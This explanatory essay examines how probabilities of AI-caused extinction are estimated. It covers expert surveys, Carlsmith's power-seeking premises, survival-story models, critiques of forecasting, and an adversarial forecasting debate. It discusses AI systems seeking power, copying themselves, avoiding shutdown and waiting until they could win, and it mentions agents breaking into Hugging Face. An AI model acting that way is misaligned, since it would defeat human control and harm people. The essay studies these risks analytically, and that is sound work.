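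The word "catastrophe" can also cover much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk and counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. These estimates can't be compared directly with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert gave 1 per cent by 2030 even with rapid progress.

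The estimates are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers a decade, while many of the other figures run to 2100. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 54 per cent, more than twice the safety leaders' median. If nearly all of the danger came in the first decade, the chance by 2100 would be only slightly above 10 per cent. Hubinger didn't say in his statement which he had in mind.

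*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows most clearly how the choice of respondents affects the estimates. It surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, they put the chance of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People worried about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it. The comparison isn't exact, because the Harvard survey asked people to choose from ranges and took place more than two years later.

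It also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine a future without restrictions on AI. Most other surveys leave respondents to judge what governments will do. Klainerman mentions a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so that expert's forecasts of catastrophe presumably allow for some such action.

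Readers of Hanania's article point out that it is a mistake to cite low forecasts as a reason not to regulate, because those forecasts may already assume that regulation is likely. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent without regulation and 5 per cent with it, and thinks regulation is 80 per cent likely. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5, or 14 per cent. If a government were reassured by that figure and decided not to regulate, the same person's estimate would rise to 50 per cent.

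## Can the probability of extinction be calculated?

Most people who have stated a p(doom) have not shown how they reached it. A few researchers have tried to calculate one by dividing the disaster into steps, estimating the chance of each step and multiplying. Readers can then see which assumptions produce the answer and substitute their own.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table calls them "strategic systems". Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

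| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build strategic systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
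| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The claim that safe goals are harder to build in than ability enters through the third premise. Carlsmith gives that premise only 40 per cent, partly because training and testing might remove most of the power-seeking that developers can observe. His final answer would be 1.3 per cent if he had given it 10 per cent, 11.6 if he had given it 90, and only 12.8 if he had been certain of it. So someone who accepted everything Yudkowsky says about goals would still be far from his conclusion, unless they also gave up Carlsmith's hope that people will heed early warnings and contain the damage. Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the end of human control.

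Some of Carlsmith's figures are out of date. In 2021 he was unsure whether planning would be useful enough for companies to want it, but they now sell agents for long tasks. Setting his first two premises to 100 per cent gives an overall probability of 9.9 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, though his report keeps the original six figures. He never put much weight on these figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

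Carlsmith's original figure of 5 per cent is also a probability of permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill everyone about a quarter of the time. If so, Carlsmith's figure implies about a 1.3 per cent chance of extinction.

### Too many steps

Multiplying many probabilities can make a conclusion look less likely than it is, a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the result. If someone never gives a step more than 90 per cent, the conclusion of a six-step argument can get 53 per cent at most, and splitting the same argument into twelve steps lowers that maximum to 28 per cent.

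People may also forget to assume that the earlier steps are true when they judge the later ones. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is hard, each of three safeguards has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 20 per cent chance. Each safeguard then has a 50 per cent chance of failing overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. The right answer is 26 per cent, the average of the 51.2 per cent chance that all three fail if control is hard and the 0.8 per cent chance if it is easy. Each failure is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next failure more likely, so the probabilities to multiply are 50, 68 and 76 per cent.

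Carlsmith discusses both problems. He also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a strategic system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two to it.

To check for bias, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. The check is weak because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his figures consistent.

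A short argument can mislead in the opposite direction by hiding conditions that all have to hold. Carlsmith felt that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also worried that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already shared his concern.

### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They ask how humanity might survive, and describe four ways:

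- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of failure, judging each safeguard on the assumption that the earlier ones have already failed. If each has an even chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the chance of destruction is one in ten thousand, and at 10 per cent each it is about 66 per cent. Someone who has most faith in AI having good goals might give the four safeguards, in order, 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chances of working, which leaves a 21.6 per cent chance of destruction. Cappelen and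 colleagues also describe a pessimist who gives each safeguard between a 5 and 25 per cent chance. They calculate a 24 to 81 per cent chance of destruction, but the lower figure should be about 32, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

They conclude that estimating the danger at below 5 per cent requires great confidence. To get below that figure, someone who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must also think that, if it does, good goals and oversight between them have more than a 75 per cent chance of saving us.

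A person with consistent opinions about the same outcome and date should get the same answer from this model and Carlsmith's, because each of his premises describes the failure of some way to avoid disaster. But the framing changes which claims people treat as speculative. Someone who never gives a speculative claim a probability above 30 per cent will put the danger at 0.8 per cent (0.3⁴) at most if asked about four steps towards disaster. If asked instead about four ways to survive, the same person will give each at least a 70 per cent chance of failing, which puts the danger at 24 per cent (0.7⁴) or more, at least 29 times as high.

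Cappelen and colleagues intend this shift in the burden of proof. A commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes the shift as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. That assumption needs as much defence as the usual one that humanity will survive. The list of ways to survive may also be incomplete. A fifth way, with a 20 per cent chance of working if the other four failed, would reduce the estimated probability of extinction from 6.25 per cent to 5 per cent.

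The two models also estimate different things. Cappelen and colleagues look several thousand years ahead, and they count a drastic fall in population or the loss of all meaningful human choice as destruction. They rely on this long period in a reply to critics, saying that even nation-states pose a serious risk of an extinction-level disaster over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year would add up to about 5 per cent between 2021 and 2070, but to 86 per cent over two thousand years. A high figure from their model can therefore be compatible with a low one for this century.

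### Averages and ranges

Since nobody knows the right probability for each step, some forecasters use ranges instead of single values. Bates does this for a chain of conditional probabilities in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest. His best estimate for the probability of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 per cent, but he considers averages misleading here and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent.

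A simple example shows why averages should be distrusted. If each of six steps has a probability of either 20 or 80 per cent, with an even chance of each, the average of the product is 1.6 per cent, but the median is only 0.4 per cent. The product is below the average about two times in three. The average is higher than the median because in a few combinations nearly every step has a probability of 80 per cent, and the product can then be as high as 26 per cent.

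The average, however, is usually the right figure for deciding what to do. Suppose one of ten identical-looking doors leads to certain death and the other nine are safe. A person who picks a door at random has a 10 per cent chance of dying, even though the median risk across the doors is zero. The range is useful for showing how much better the decision could be if the person found out more before choosing.

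Ranges also do not solve the problems of chaining premises together. Carlsmith sampled from ranges for his premises and got a narrower spread than his 1 to 40 per cent, but he warned that the sampling missed some of the ways the premises depend on one another.

### No past cases, no theory, no score

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of extinction as a basis for government policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, reissued 2026) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three are missing for extinction caused by AI.

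Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The unknowns about AI concern technical progress and government, which nobody can model as reliably.

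The remaining support for an estimate is the forecaster's record, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scoring barely penalises mistakes about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, which uses the same −log *p* penalty that trains language models, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, it would take about a trillion.

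Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and that only about one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect them in similar ways, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. A test made up entirely of rare events would need even fewer. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to events that happen once in a million times, about 300 independent questions will expose the error, because if 1 per cent were right, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happened. Researchers could therefore check whether forecasters exaggerate rare dangers in general, but they could not show that a good result on floods or bank failures applied to superintelligence.

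Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published numbers are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rules may raise the numbers further. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who cannot decide between a risk of 0.1 per cent and one of 10 per cent will do best by answering about 5 per cent, which is about fifty times the lower figure but half the higher one. But that answer is the average of the two, as with the doors, so it isn't an exaggeration if the forecaster's doubt is genuine.

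Their objection is strongest against officials who treat a number as a measurement. Putting a number on a vague fear adds no information if officials then interpret the number as a vague feeling. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists.

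### Deciding without a reliable number

Nobody can show that the risk is small without estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. A reader of their essay asks how they can be confident of this after arguing that the danger can't be estimated. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader replies that policies should also help if the risk is high.

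Governments have to choose some policy, and every choice implies a rough judgement about the risk. Consider a safety measure that would remove a tenth of the chance that all 8 billion people die, at a cost equivalent to a million deaths because it delays new medicines. It saves lives on average if the risk is above 0.125 per cent:

1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion) = 0.00125

Someone who accepts these figures but rejects the measure because the danger is too small is treating the risk as below that threshold, even if they never state a probability. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts, so the measure would be justified on either estimate. If it cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 1.25 per cent, and only the experts' estimate would justify it. An imprecise estimate can therefore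 be enough for some decisions but not for others.

This reasoning can go wrong in a way that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction also counts as the loss of ten quadrillion future lives, the probability needed to justify the same measure falls to about one in a billion. At that point almost any imaginable danger would justify almost any sacrifice. One can avoid this problem by refusing to act on probabilities so small that no evidence could distinguish them from zero, but that rule would not exclude the estimates of several per cent.

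The calculation also doesn't explain where the "tenth" comes from. Another reader of the essay points out that policy depends on how much a measure would change the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show. Unlike asteroid risk, AI risk has no clear baseline of what would happen if people did nothing, because people create the danger, and companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

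Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument against using such numbers is that a democratic state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it needs reasons it can explain to the public. That is a good reason to demand more than a survey median before banning a technology. But governments also prepare for wars and epidemics unlike any before, and they can't put off those decisions until a reference class exists.

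### A debate that changed few minds

If arguments about AI risk were strong enough to justify a number, we might expect careful people who heard them all to move closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of this, run in April and May 2023. The test brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts in the field who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

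During the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those who changed their estimates said the debate was not the reason.

The groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

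Arithmetic helps to explain why evidence does so little to narrow the disagreement. If a warning sign is ten times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, both groups should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten when they see it. The sceptic's 0.12 per cent becomes about 1.2 per cent, and the worried participant's 20 per cent becomes about 71 per cent. Both have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The sceptic would need to see three independent signs of that strength to put the probability above 50 per cent.

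The two groups' starting points therefore mattered a great deal, and they came largely from different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, as when large mammals died out after people reached most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much in predicting the future. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the worried group's own account of its position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the sceptics' account of that position left out. So real forecasters also differed over whether to count the steps to disaster or the conditions for survival.

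The sceptics and the worried group disagreed less than one would think from the headline figures. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at most economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, to a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

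Public arguments follow a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts or about whether survival mattered. They differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, disagreed about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The method also reconstructs premises that speakers left unstated, though the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. The result suggests that evidence could in principle settle more of this dispute than it could if the two sides disagreed mainly about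 values.

### Does short-range accuracy help?

If people who forecast the near future well also tended to share one view of extinction, that would be some reason to trust it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament were known by mid-2025. Those 38 questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

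The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The AI experts had given a probability of extinction about eight times higher than the superforecasters had, and the similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-range risk. The comparison is rough because the experts included specialists in other dangers, and because a group average does not show whether the group's most accurate members were more or less worried than the rest.

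Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rank individuals reliably. If they had all been independent yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time would match or beat one who is right 80 per cent of the time in about one comparison out of five.

Participants who were better at predicting one another's forecasts tended to give lower estimates. This is an indirect measure of accuracy, but there is some evidence that people who do well on it are also good at short-range forecasting. Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters who scored in the top fifth on this measure gave a median of 0.088 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 per cent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure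 because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may just mean that they knew one another's opinions.

### Forecasts that events can test

A conditional forecast, which gives the risk for each of several possible futures, can partly replace a single probability. The 2026 panel, for example, put the risk at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. In 2030 people will be able to see which description fits better and drop the other figure, although events could never confirm either one. Conditional forecasts also separate disagreements about when powerful AI will arrive from disagreements about how dangerous it will be. They would be most useful to governments if they compared policies, for instance by estimating the risk with and without compulsory outside testing.

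Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but warn that the milestones' definitions must match what people care about. In 2024 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

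Researchers can also check forecasts of smaller disasters, like those in the project that Harford describes, against what happens. In principle, they could extrapolate from small AI accidents to large ones, as they do with asteroids. The result would depend heavily on how much rarer deadlier accidents are. Suppose an AI accident kills at least 100 people once a year. If accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, one that kills 8 billion would happen about once in 80 million years. If accidents ten times as deadly are half as common, it would happen about once in 240 years.

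The method also assumes that the same process causes small and large disasters. A system that waited until it could win might cause no small disasters. Better indicators of that danger are tests of what models can do and records of how they behave when given no sign that they are being watched. The sceptics in the 2023 debate said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to providing such a demonstration, although they made no apparent attempt to avoid being shut down.

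Even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful if it predicts the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. He suggests they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer. Similarly, a government with a precise p(doom) would still not know whether to guard against a sudden attack or a slow loss of control, which call for different precautions.
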